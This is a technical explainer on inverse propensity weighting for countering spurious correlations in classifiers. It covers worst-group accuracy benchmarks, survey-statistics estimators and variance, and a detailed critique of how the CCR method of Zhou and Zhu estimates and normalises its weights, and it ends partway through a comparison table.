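# Inverse propensity weighting against spurious correlations: how the weights are estimated and how much the estimator matters

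## Spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy and weighting by inverse probability

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) is a method for learning about a population from a sample that over-represents some of its members. It weights each observation by the inverse of its probability of being sampled, so observations less likely to be sampled count for more. Survey statisticians introduced the idea, and researchers studying treatment effects adopted it for data in which treatments were not assigned at random.

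Machine-learning researchers use the same idea against spurious correlations. A spurious attribute is a property of the input that tends to occur with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A classifier, which learns from labelled examples to label new ones, may learn to rely on the attribute, and it then fails on examples where the two do not occur together. An obvious remedy is to retrain with more weight on those examples. This would be easy if data sets recorded the attribute, but most do not, so the weights must be based on an estimate.

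### How a background comes to predict a label

The usual illustration is the Waterbirds data set. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of ocean, lake or one of two kinds of forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds.

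A model that ignored the bird and used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of the training images. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), aims to minimise the average loss, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the true label. The background rule is wrong on only 5% of the images in that average.

A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which are rare within their classes because they break the correlation. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land.

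Mean accuracy is accuracy over the whole test set. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. An invented test set of 1,000 images, with the same 95-to-5 split, shows how far apart they can be.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 760 | 755 | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 32 | 80.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 190 | 184 | 96.8% |
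| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 4 | 40.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 975 | 97.5% |

The model's mean accuracy is 97.5% and its worst-group accuracy (WGA) is 40%. If it classified all ten waterbirds on land correctly, the mean would rise by only 0.6 points, but the WGA would rise to 80%.

Ten images are also too few to measure a group's accuracy well, since a single one moves the WGA by ten points. For that reason, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in their validation and test sets, then computed mean accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* set. This weighting matters when comparing papers, because without it the invented model above would have a mean of about 85% on evenly split backgrounds.

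### The four benchmarks

Most papers in this literature use three other data sets alongside Waterbirds. One is CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits that the model classifies as blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for which a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradicting sentences often contain words such as "never" or "nothing", so negation is the spurious attribute. The smallest of the six groups, pairs whose second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

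CivilComments contains comments on online articles, labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of certain demographic identities correlate with toxicity. The version in the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) marks eight identities, and the score is the lowest accuracy over the sixteen combinations of identity and label. A comment may mention several identities or none, so these groups overlap and leave some comments out. A comment that mentions two identities belongs to two groups, which may make up different shares of the data. Weighting by group therefore requires a rule for such comments and is less clear-cut here than on the other three datasets.

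Models trained with ERM show the same pattern on all four datasets. The figures for the first three come from Sagawa and colleagues, and those for CivilComments come from *WILDS*.

| Benchmark | Mean accuracy | WGA | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 37.3 |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 53.7 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 16.8 |
| CivilComments | 92.2% | 56.0% | 36.2 |

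The Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI models all classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly. They had fitted the rare examples without learning anything from them that carried over to new ones.

An ERM baseline also depends heavily on how long the model trains and how strongly it is regularized. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the Waterbirds model after one pass through the data, WGA on the test set was 6.7%, and with a strong penalty on large parameters it was 21.3%. Mean accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. Kumar (2026) reports a recent baseline of 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, close to the 60.0% in the table.

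*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still reports results on the Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments benchmarks, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses worst-group accuracy (WGA) as its primary measure.

### Training in two stages

When group labels are known, the weights can be computed directly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use ERM with each example's loss divided by the fraction of the training set that belongs to its group. This gives every group the same total weight. A waterbird on land, from a group with 1.2% of the images, gets a weight of about 86. Weights computed from true group labels are called oracle weights, and they are the standard against which estimated weights are compared.

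Guessing the group labels is necessary because annotating them costs money. For CivilComments, someone would have to read every comment and mark every identity it mentions. The common method has two stages. The first trains a model by ERM on the class labels and uses its predictions on the training set to give each example a weight. The second trains a whole network, or only its last layer, on the weighted loss.

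Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Just Train Twice* that an ERM model of limited capacity fits the groups in which the spurious correlation holds and fails on the others, so its mistakes, the error set, should contain a high proportion of minority examples. Methods differ in how they turn mistakes or confidence into weights. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024), for instance, counts the errors within each class.

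Much of this argument depends on the model having "limited capacity". A fully trained Waterbirds model makes no mistakes on its training set, so its error set is empty. The model stopped after one pass was right on only 7.1% of its worst training group, which would be four images in a group of 56. Someone therefore has to choose when to stop the first stage, and Liu and colleagues do this using a small validation set that does have group labels.

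Claims to work "without group labels" therefore need checking. *Discovering Latent Groups* sorts competing methods into those that need group labels for the training data, those that need them only for validation, and those that need none. Kumar aims for a method of the last kind, using a signal available after training has converged. A fixed perturbation of the input flips the model's prediction far more often on examples where the spurious correlation does not hold.

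### Dividing by the probability of being observed

The theory behind the weights comes from sample surveys. People who answer a survey differ from people who do not, and a larger sample does not remove this difference. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in their guide to the survey-weighting package *balance*, give the example of the *Literary Digest*, which collected about 2.4 million replies before the 1936 American election and predicted the wrong winner.

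Horvitz and Thompson proposed the correction in 1952. Suppose a population has n members, and member i has a value yᵢ and a known probability πᵢ of entering the sample. Let tᵢ be 1 if the member enters and 0 if not. The estimate of the population mean is

(1/n) Σ tᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ.

Only sampled members contribute to the estimate, since tᵢ is 0 for the rest. Each sampled member is weighted by 1/πᵢ, so one with a 1 in 20 chance of being sampled counts as 20 members. The estimate is unbiased because tᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, so the average of tᵢ/πᵢ over repeated samples is πᵢ/πᵢ = 1, and each yᵢ enters the expected sum exactly once.

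The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's loss. If a model has a loss of 0.1 on each of 500 pictures of waterbirds on water and 0.9 on each of 500 pictures of waterbirds on land, its mean loss is 0.5. A collector then keeps each water picture with probability 0.95 and each land picture with probability 0.05, which leaves about 475 water pictures and 25 land pictures. Their mean loss is 0.14, which makes the model look better than it is. Dividing each loss by the probability that its picture was kept gives a total of 475 × 0.1/0.95 = 50 for the water pictures and 25 × 0.9/0.05 = 450 for the land pictures. The sum is 500, and dividing it by the original 1,000 pictures gives 0.5 again.

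Zhou and Zhu justify weighted training by imagining an ideal data set in which every value of the spurious attribute is equally common within each class, and treating the real training set as the observed part of it. The propensity is then the probability that an example of a given class has a given value of the attribute. Post-stratification, a simpler related method from survey statistics, sorts respondents into cells and scales each cell to its proper share. Oracle weights amount to post-stratification with equal shares as the target.

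In studies of treatment effects, the propensity score *e* is the probability that a person receives the treatment, given characteristics recorded beforehand. Treated people get weight 1/*e* and untreated people get weight 1/(1 − *e*), so that each weighted group resembles the whole population. For the method to work, treatment must not depend on how people would have fared with or without it, among those with the same recorded characteristics. Everyone must also have had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated (positivity, or overlap).

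Both have counterparts for spurious correlations. Weighting can only multiply the examples that exist, so the few waterbirds on land in the training set must be typical of waterbirds on land. If the training set has no waterbirds on land, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

Some neural network training losses already use weights of this kind. Wu, Inouye and Xie (2025), in *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals*, use them to train a generative model of treatment outcomes. They cross-fit the propensities, so the estimate for each person comes from a model that was not trained on that person. Liu and colleagues, in their two-stage method, instead evaluate the first-stage model on its own training examples.

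Minimising an unbiased estimate of the loss does not guarantee a good classifier. A network with enough parameters can drive the loss on every training example to zero, and the weighted average is then zero under any weights. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) find that upweighting minority groups fails in such networks.

### Why small probabilities cause trouble

The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off in any one sample, and nearly all the noise comes from the members with the lowest probabilities. One member's term, tᵢyᵢ/πᵢ, has variance yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ, which is about 0.05yᵢ² at a probability of 0.95, 19yᵢ² at 0.05 and 99yᵢ² at 0.01.

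If the collector had happened to get 30 land pictures instead of 25, the estimated loss would have been 0.59. With 20 it would have been 0.41. Dividing the weighted sum by the total of the weights, instead of by the 1,000 pictures they are supposed to represent, removes part of this swing. With 30 land pictures the weights add up to 1,100, and the estimate becomes 0.54. With 20 land pictures it becomes 0.46.

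This self-normalised version, also called Hájek's estimator, divides by the sum of the weights, whereas the Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides by n. It is slightly biased in small samples, but Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, note that it is often more precise. In training, using one divisor for the whole data set rescales the loss but does not change which parameters minimise it.

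The effective sample size puts a number on what unequal weights cost. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same variance as the weighted sample:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Of the collector's 500 pictures, the 475 on water each have weight 1.05 and the 25 on land each have weight 20. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 10,526, so the effective sample size is 95, about a fifth of the actual sample. Sarig and colleagues point out that the formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being studied. In a classifier that relies on a spurious attribute, the heavily weighted examples are the ones with high loss, so the effective sample size is better read as a measure of how concentrated the weights are than as an exact measure of precision.

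The usual safeguards are clipping, which caps large weights, and trimming, which drops the observations that have them. Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas (2020), in *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification*, describe the common defaults as capping weights at their 10th and 90th percentiles and excluding everyone whose propensity score is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Neither default suits spurious correlations. Among the collector's pictures, 95% have the small weight, so the 90th percentile equals the small weight, and the cap would give every picture the same weight. The trimming rule is worse, because it would discard every image in the Waterbirds training set. With class as the only recorded characteristic, the propensity of a water background is 0.95 for waterbirds and 0.05 for landbirds, and the rule excludes both values.

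A fixed cap is more sensible. Capping the weights at 10 raises the effective sample size of the 500 pictures from 95 to 186, but it also reduces the land pictures' share of the total weight from a half to a third, and the self-normalised estimate of the loss is 0.37 when the true value is 0.5. Clipping reduces variance but adds bias, in this case towards the majority. Kang and Schafer advise against trimming on principle, because the units with the lowest propensities are the most informative about the missing units.

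### When the propensities are wrong

So far the probabilities have been known. Kang and Schafer studied the effect of estimating them with a slightly wrong model. They simulated a population with a true mean of 210, in which about half the values were missing and the observed half averaged 200. One set of estimates used the correct logistic regression for the propensities, and the other used distorted versions of the same variables. Standard checks gave little reason to change the distorted model, whose fitted values correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct one.

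With the correct model, the root mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate fell from 3.86 at 200 units to 1.81 at 1,000, but with the wrong model it rose from 8.35 to 12.10. The plain average of the observed values would have been off by about 10. Weighting with the wrong model still usually helped, since the median error at 1,000 units was only 2.80, but occasional samples with a few enormous weights produced very large errors.

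Coarser propensities gave smaller errors. When Kang and Schafer sorted the same wrong estimates into five bins and weighted by bin, the typical error at 1,000 units was 3.19. This is mildly encouraging for estimators that sort each class into only two cells, because their weights become extreme only if a cell is nearly empty.

Zhou and colleagues tested other replacements, among them overlap weights, which shrink the influence of people who were almost certain to be treated or almost certain not to be. In their simulations with limited overlap and misspecified propensity models, these consistently had less bias and error than plain inverse weights. The gain does not carry over directly to spurious correlations, because overlap weights multiply the inverse weights by a factor that depends on the recorded characteristics. If class is the only recorded characteristic, the factor is the same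 for every example in a class, so a waterbird on land would still count 19 times as much as one on water.

Much current work on treatment effects does without a propensity model. In *A Weighting Framework for Clusters as Confounders in Observational Studies*, Ben-Michael, Feller and Keele (2026) observe that modelled weights balance the characteristics of the treated and control groups only indirectly, and often poorly in finite samples. They favour balancing weights, which come from an optimisation that targets the balance itself. Such methods need the characteristics on record. Analysts also need them for the routine check of whether the two groups look alike after weighting, so they cannot make that check on a training set where the spurious attribute is unrecorded.

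## Counting a first-stage model's errors within each class

Within each class, Zhou and Zhu treat the examples that the first-stage model classifies correctly as the majority group and the ones it misclassifies as the minority group, and they weight each example by the inverse of its group's share. This weighting is one part of their text classifier, the Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR), which they presented at the NAACL conference in 2025. The derivation is in their *Towards Robust Text Classification* (2024), which is the NAACL paper under another title.

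The derivation concludes with a claim of unbiasedness that is true within each class but does not determine the balance between classes. Inferring groups from errors also requires assumptions that at least two of CCR's four data sets do not meet.

### From an ideal data set to a weighted loss

The derivation starts from the ideal data set mentioned earlier, in which the values of the spurious attribute are equally common within each class. Let it have N examples, C classes and K attribute values. The ideal loss is the plain average over this set,

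L_ideal = (1/N) Σ Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i.

Let oᵢ be 1 if example i is in the real training set and 0 if not, and let pⱼₖ be the probability that the real set includes a given example of class j with attribute value k. Ordinary training minimises

L_real = (1/N) Σ oᵢ Lᵢ,

apart from a constant factor. The expected value of L_real is (1/N) Σ pⱼₖ Lᵢ, which is biased towards the majority groups because their probabilities are higher.

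The same set-up appears in recommender systems. People mostly rate films they like, so the recorded ratings are a skewed sample of the full table of users and films. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) correct for this by giving every entry in the table its own probability of being observed and dividing the entry's loss by that probability. With the true probabilities, the result is unbiased for the same reason as the Horvitz-Thompson estimate.

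Zhou and Zhu instead reach their weights by making the groups in a class count equally. Suppose the real set has n examples, of which nⱼ belong to class j and nⱼₖ to the group with class j and attribute value k. They average the loss within each group, average the K results within each class, and combine the classes in proportion to their sizes:

L = (1/n) Σⱼ (nⱼ/K) Σₖ (mean loss in group j,k).

Multiplied out, this gives each example the weight nⱼ/(K nⱼₖ). The fraction nⱼₖ/nⱼ is the group's share of its class. In a large data set it approaches the propensity. Since the shares are unknown without group labels, Zhou and Zhu replace them with an estimate p̂ⱼₖ:

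L_IPW = (1/N) Σ oᵢ Lᵢ / (K p̂ⱼₖ).

The divisor has changed from n to N along the way, which only rescales the loss.

Zhou and Zhu add that earlier reweighting methods, including the two-stage method of Liu and colleagues, are versions of L_IPW with other estimates of the propensity. Any method with positive weights can be written this way, because a weight w always corresponds to p̂ = 1/(Kw), so this gives no reason to think that a particular set of weights estimates a propensity well.

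### Unbiased within classes, not between them

To find the expected value of L_IPW for a fixed p̂, replace each oᵢ with its probability:

(1/N) Σ Lᵢ pⱼₖ / (K p̂ⱼₖ).

This equals the ideal loss when p̂ⱼₖ = pⱼₖ/K, and Zhou and Zhu state exactly that condition. But p̂ⱼₖ is supposed to estimate the group's share of its class, which is a different number. All the groups of a class have the same size in the ideal set, so their expected sizes in the real set are proportional to their probabilities. The share therefore tends to

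qⱼₖ = pⱼₖ / Σₜ pⱼₜ,

where the sum runs over the K attribute values. The unbiasedness condition divides by K, and the share divides by a sum of K probabilities. The two agree only if every probability is 1, and then no examples are missing and there is nothing to correct.

Write p̄ⱼ for the average of the K probabilities in class j. It is also the expected fraction of the class's ideal examples that reach the real set. The share qⱼₖ is then pⱼₖ/K divided by p̄ⱼ, and a loss weighted by the true shares has the expected value

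(1/N) Σⱼ p̄ⱼ Σᵢ Lᵢ,

where the inner sum covers the ideal examples of class j. Within a class every example carries the same factor, so the groups are balanced as intended. Across classes the factors can differ.

A lemma from Schnabel and colleagues also gives this result. If a wrong propensity P̂ replaces the true P, an example's expected contribution falls short by the fraction 1 − P/P̂. For weights based on shares, that fraction is 1 − p̄ⱼ. If half of every class is missing, the loss is half its ideal value for any model, so the same model minimises it. If the missing fraction differs between classes, the loss effectively contains unintended class weights.

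Waterbirds shows how large these can be. The weights in the third column below use true shares. The weights in the last column make the loss unbiased for an ideal set in which all four groups have 3,498 images, the size of the largest group.

| Group | Training images | Weight from share of class | Weight for four equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
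| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.53 | 3.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 9.9 | 62.5 |

The last column is 1.9 times the third for landbirds and 6.3 times for waterbirds. Relative to four equal groups, weights from shares therefore favour landbirds by a factor of 3.3, which is the ratio of the class sizes in the training set. If a well-calibrated model would give an image a 50% probability of showing a waterbird under equal groups, it would give the same image 23% under weights from shares.

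Either column could be right, because the size of the ideal classes can't be determined from the training set. The 3,498 and 184 landbirds could be what remains of two groups of 3,498 or of two groups of 10,000. Only the ratio of the probabilities within a class can be estimated from the data. If the ideal set has the same class proportions as the real one, p̄ⱼ is the same for every class, and Zhou and Zhu's loss is unbiased up to a constant that doesn't affect training. If the ideal set has equal classes, the loss needs an additional class weight. Zhou and Zhu don't settle which is intended, since they divide by a cell's share of the class in the derivation but by its share of the whole data set when they describe the estimator.

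### An earlier use on sentence pairs

Researchers had applied inverse propensity scores to text classification some years earlier. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) studied question pairs from Quora, labelled as duplicates or not. They found that a classifier could reach 79.6% accuracy without reading the questions, using only the number of times each question occurred in the data and the number of other questions paired with both. Always guessing the more common label would have been right half the time.

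Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the pairs were chosen. In their model, the compilers looked for either a duplicate or a non-duplicate, with the probability of each depending on those counts, and kept a pair only if its label matched what they were looking for. Each pair is weighted by one over the probability of such a match. They prove that the weighted loss is unbiased, up to a constant, for a population in which the counts do not predict the label.

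Zhang and colleagues treat classes more explicitly than CCR does. The formula requires the proportion of duplicates in the target population, which is not in the data, so they set it to a value that keeps the balance between the two labels unchanged after weighting. The same convention makes the unbiasedness claim above hold.

The weights they obtained ran from 0.51 to 4,953, with a mean of 1. Even so, weighting raised accuracy on two other data sets of sentence pairs, from 51.9% to 56.8% on one and from 65.0% to 66.1% on the other. Unlike CCR, which has to work without the attribute itself, they had a record of the features behind the bias and could fit a model to them.

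### From errors to weights

After the first stage, Zhou and Zhu run the model on its own training set and sort each class into correct and misclassified examples. This makes 2C cells for C classes. If e is the error share of a class, the estimated propensity is e for the misclassified examples and 1 − e for the rest. With K = 2, the weights are

1/(2e) for a misclassified example and 1/(2(1 − e)) for a correct one.

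Suppose the first-stage model makes 50 errors on the 1,000 examples of class A and 60 errors on the 3,000 examples of class B.

| Class | Cell | Examples | Share of class | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 950 | 95% | 0.53 | 500 |
| A | Misclassified | 50 | 5% | 10 | 500 |
| B | Correct | 2,940 | 98% | 0.51 | 1,500 |
| B | Misclassified | 60 | 2% | 25 | 1,500 |

Class B has more errors than class A, but they make up a smaller share of the class, so each one counts 2.5 times as much as an error in class A. In both classes the two cells have equal total weight, and each class's total weight equals its number of examples. A single count over both classes would give 110 errors in 4,000 examples and a weight of 18 for every error. Errors are counted within each class because the propensity is defined conditional on the class.

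With these weights, the effective sample size of a class is 4e(1 − e) times its actual size. That gives 190 for class A and 235 for class B. Class B has three times as many examples, but its weights are so uneven that its effective sample size for estimating an average loss is not much larger than class A's.

The weight also becomes more sensitive to the count as errors get rarer. If the model made 20 errors in class B instead of 60, each would have a weight of 75, and a single error would have a weight of 1,500. With no errors, the cell is empty and the weighted loss reduces to ordinary training for that class. If the model misclassified half the class, every weight would be 1. The weights therefore depend partly on how long the first stage is trained and how strongly it is regularised, even though neither appears in the formula.

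Zhou and Zhu acknowledge that an inaccurate p̂ leaves the loss biased. Schnabel and colleagues' results suggest that rough propensities can be enough. In their simulations with film ratings, weighted estimates of a recommender's accuracy were never worse than unweighted ones, even as the estimated propensities were made less accurate. Their error bound also suggests that overestimating small propensities can help if the fall in variance outweighs the added bias. However, their estimator relied on a small sample of ratings missing purely at random. The nearest equivalent for a classifier would be a small set of examples with group labels, and the error count is meant to avoid the need for such labels.

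### When an error share is a propensity

The derivation allows any number of attribute values, but splitting examples into correct and misclassified gives only two cells per class. Suppose three attribute values occur 900, 80 and 20 times in a class of 1,000 examples. Even if the model misclassifies exactly the 100 examples with the two rarer values, all 100 get the same weight of 5. The rarest group then has a tenth of the class's total weight, instead of the third it would have under the derivation.

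With two values, the errors still have to coincide with the minority group. Zhou and Zhu list the true group sizes for their four data sets, so it is easy to work out the weights that the error count should reproduce. Two are MultiNLI and CivilComments, with the identities in CivilComments merged into a single yes-or-no attribute. The other two are smaller and partly artificial. In Yelp-Author-Style, restaurant and business reviews are written in the style of Hemingway or Shakespeare, with Hemingway's style more common at a rating of 2 and Shakespeare's at a rating of 4. In Beer-Concept-Occurrence, the label depends on a comment about a beer's palate, and the spurious attribute is an added comment about its appearance or aroma.

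| Data set and class | Minority group | Share of class | Weight from true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, not toxic | mentions an identity | 37.8% | 1.3 |
| CivilComments, toxic | mentions no identity | 41.7% | 1.2 |
| MultiNLI, contradiction | contains a negation | 16.3% | 3.1 |
| MultiNLI, entailment | contains a negation | 2.2% | 22.6 |
| MultiNLI, neutral | contains a negation | 2.9% | 17.2 |
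| Yelp, rating 2 | Shakespeare's style | 23.8% | 2.1 |
| Yelp, rating 4 | Hemingway's style | 27.6% | 1.8 |
| Beer, low rating | comment on aroma | 35.4% | 1.4 |
| Beer, high rating | comment on appearance | 13.1% | 3.8 |

On CivilComments the true weights are close to 1. The first-stage model would have to misclassify about 38% of the training comments to reproduce them, but a model trained with ERM classifies about 93% of the test comments correctly. If it misclassified 5% of the non-toxic comments, each misclassified comment would get a weight of 10, whereas the derivation gives 1.3 to a non-toxic comment that mentions an identity. The error count therefore cannot be a good estimate of the propensity on this dataset, though it may still be useful, mainly for emphasising hard examples.

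MultiNLI breaks a different assumption. Zhou and Zhu describe each class as having a majority group with its own attribute value, so a model that relies on the attribute is right on the majority and wrong on the minority. In MultiNLI, however, sentence pairs without negation are the majority in all three classes. A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction tends to fail on contradictions without negation, which make up 84% of their class. The error count would then raise the weight of the majority group and lower that of the minority. This could still help the classifier by weakening the link between negation and contradiction, but it moves the class away from the equal groups in the derivation.

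It can be unclear which attribute a first-stage model's errors follow. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, call model errors an "opaque proxy for group structure" and look for attributes they can name. They have a language model propose surface patterns in the text and write each one as a small program that returns true or false. They keep the patterns that reliably occur with a class label, then test whether editing them out of examples changes the classifier's prediction. The patterns that do change it serve as group labels.

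On MultiNLI, nine of ten patterns passed for the language model BERT, but only six passed for a related model, RoBERTa, which did not rely on the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. Two first-stage models trained on the same data can therefore make errors that reflect different attributes. This is partly an advantage, because a correlation that the model ignores needs no correction. But it also means that an error share depends on the model as much as on the data set, while the propensity in the derivation depends only on the data set.

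Kumar also divides each class into two cells, but according to whether blurring an image changes a fully trained model's prediction, not whether the model misclassifies the image. All cells get equal total weight. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the majority groups are much larger, only 169 of the 462 images whose prediction changed came from a minority group.

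These cells give a poor estimate of the propensity. The estimated minority share of landbirds is about 10%, double the true figure. After weighting, landbirds on water have about 18% of their class's weight and waterbirds on land about 26%, instead of the 50% that correct cells would give them. But WGA still rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using true group labels. This is one run on one data set, but it suggests that partly balancing the groups can bring most of the benefit.

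### The rest of CCR

CCR has two other parts, and both affect its results. The first stage fine-tunes BERT with an extra layer that reduces each text to a vector of 128 features (150 for the beer reviews). Zhou and Zhu add a penalty to the loss to discourage these features from varying together, hoping that spurious and relevant information will end up in separate features.

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) introduced the penalty in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*. It is half the sum of the squared covariances between different features, computed over a batch of examples. They designed it to reduce overfitting, but one of their experiments used training data with something like a spurious correlation. They trained a network to read two handwritten digits side by side, and in the training images a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right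 digit from 5 to 9. On test images without this pattern, the penalty raised accuracy on the right digit from 96.8% to 98.0%. The penalty removes only linear relationships, so the features may still depend on each other, although Zhou and Zhu describe them as independent.

In the second stage, they freeze the network and retrain only its last layer on the weighted loss. They also add a term based on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a concept from the study of causation. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an outcome would occur if a cause were present and would not occur if it were absent. It requires knowing how the same case would turn out both ways, so experiments can usually only bound it. The lower bound is

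max[0, P(outcome with the cause) − P(outcome without the cause)].

In CCR, the "cause" is one of the features and the "outcome" is the correct label. Zhou and Zhu set each feature to zero in turn and compare the model's predictions with and without it. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the bound for that feature is 0.3. They average the logarithm of the bound over all features and multiply this term by a coefficient that ranges from 0.1 to 3, depending on the data set.

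The bound printed for CCR subtracts the probability of a *wrong* label without the feature, whereas Tian and Pearl's subtracts the probability of the correct label. If the correct label has probability 0.9 with or without the feature, the correct bound is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, but the printed one is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The printed loss also adds the logarithm, although the text describes a negative logarithm. Both look like writing errors, but an implementation of CCR that followed the printed formulas would reward the wrong features.

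Even with the correct bound, the term measures how much a feature matters to the model's prediction, and a spurious feature can matter a lot. The term also averages logarithms, which change fastest near zero, so it gives the most reward for making neglected features matter more. This tends to spread the model's reliance across features instead of singling out the causal ones. Any preference for causal features therefore has to come largely from the weights, and Zhou and Zhu argue that selecting such features accurately requires an unbiased loss.

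Their ablation on the Yelp reviews switches three parts on and off: the covariance penalty (labelled "disentangle"), the PNS term ("CFS", for causal feature selection) and the weights ("IPW"). Two further variants allow a direct comparison of the estimators. They keep the penalty and the PNS term but take the weights from Liu and colleagues' method or from Automatic Feature Reweighting, which bases them on the first-stage model's confidence. CCR's main results, such as a WGA of 70.7% on CivilComments, use all three parts.

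## What the weights are normalised by

Zhou and Zhu derive their weights from a cell's share of its class but describe the estimator using the cell's share of the whole data set. In their ablation, they describe the weights a third way, as the inverse of the ratio of correct to misclassified examples in each class, "normalized across the entire training dataset". These descriptions can give different weights for the same error counts, because dividing by a share of the whole data set also balances the classes.

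### The same errors, weighted twice

The example in the last section had 50 errors among the 1,000 examples of class A and 60 among the 3,000 of class B. The errors in class A make up 1.25% of the 4,000 examples, so their inverse share is 80. The inverse shares average 4 over the whole data set because there are four cells. Dividing by 4 brings the average weight to 1, the same average that the weights from class shares already have.

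| Class | Cell | Examples | Weight from share of class | Weight from share of data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 950 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| A | Misclassified | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| B | Correct | 2,940 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| B | Misclassified | 60 | 25 | 16.7 |

In both columns, an error in class A weighs 19 times as much as a correct example of that class, and an error in class B weighs 49 times as much as a correct example of class B. With class shares, an error in class B weighs more than one in class A, but with shares of the data set it weighs less. Using shares of the data set also gives each of the four cells a total weight of 1,000, so each class has 2,000, although class B has three times as many examples.

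Let y be the label, s the spurious attribute or the cell that stands in for it, C the number of classes and K the number of attribute values. Then

1/(CK p(s, y)) = 1/(K p(s | y)) × 1/(C p(y)).

The left side is the weight computed from the share of the data set. The right side is the weight computed from the share of the class, multiplied by the usual class-balancing weight, which is 2 for class A and 0.67 for class B.

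The wording in the ablation fits either column. If "normalized" means rescaled to an average of 1, the weights are those from class shares. If it means divided by the size of the data set, they are those in the last column. Taking "ratio" literally gives another version, in which correct examples weigh 1 and errors weigh 19 or 49 before rescaling. After rescaling, the errors weigh 9.8 and 25.2, almost the same as with class shares. Only the code Zhou and Zhu have released can show which version produced the published results and whether they rescaled the weights at all.

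The choice of denominator hardly matters for most of CCR's data sets. The three classes of MultiNLI are equally large, and the two classes of Yelp reviews have 898 and 912 examples, so the ablation on Yelp would give much the same result with either denominator. The beer reviews have a class ratio of 1.5 to 1. On CivilComments, non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.8 to 1, so the two denominators give very different weights.

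### Four weightings that remove the correlation

Multiplying each example's loss by w(s, y) changes a cell's share of the total from p(s, y) to w(s, y) p(s, y). Attribute and label are independent in the weighted data if this new share is the product of a factor that depends only on the label and a factor that depends only on the attribute. Infinitely many weightings meet this condition. Four of them come from choosing, separately for the classes and the attribute values, whether to keep the original proportions or make them equal.

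- *Class-share weights*, 1/(K p(s | y)), give each cell the share p(y)/K. They keep the class proportions and make the attribute values equally common.
- *Attribute-share weights*, 1/(C p(y | s)), give each cell the share p(s)/C. They keep the attribute proportions and make the classes equal. Methods that train a deliberately biased classifier aim at this denominator.
- *Cell-share weights*, 1/(CK p(s, y)), give each cell the share 1/(CK), so they make both equal.
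- *Reweighing*, p(s)/p(s | y), gives each cell the share p(s) p(y), so it keeps both.

The last of these comes from research on discrimination. In *Data preprocessing techniques* (2012), Kamiran and Calders proposed weighting each example by the share of the data its cell would have if attribute and label were independent, divided by its actual share. Their example has ten job applicants, half of them women. Four of the five men and two of the five women are in the positive class. Under independence, women in the positive class would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data, but they make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Men in the positive class each get 0.75. After weighting, 60% of each sex is in the positive class, which matches the original overall rate.

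The table shows the four weightings applied to the true group counts that Zhou and Zhu give for CivilComments. Among non-toxic comments, 148,486 mention no identity and 90,337 mention at least one. Among toxic comments, 12,731 mention no identity and 17,784 mention at least one. The weights average 1 in every row.

| Weighting | Non-toxic, no identity | Non-toxic, identity | Toxic, no identity | Toxic, identity | Effective sample size |
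|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-share | 0.80 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 94% |
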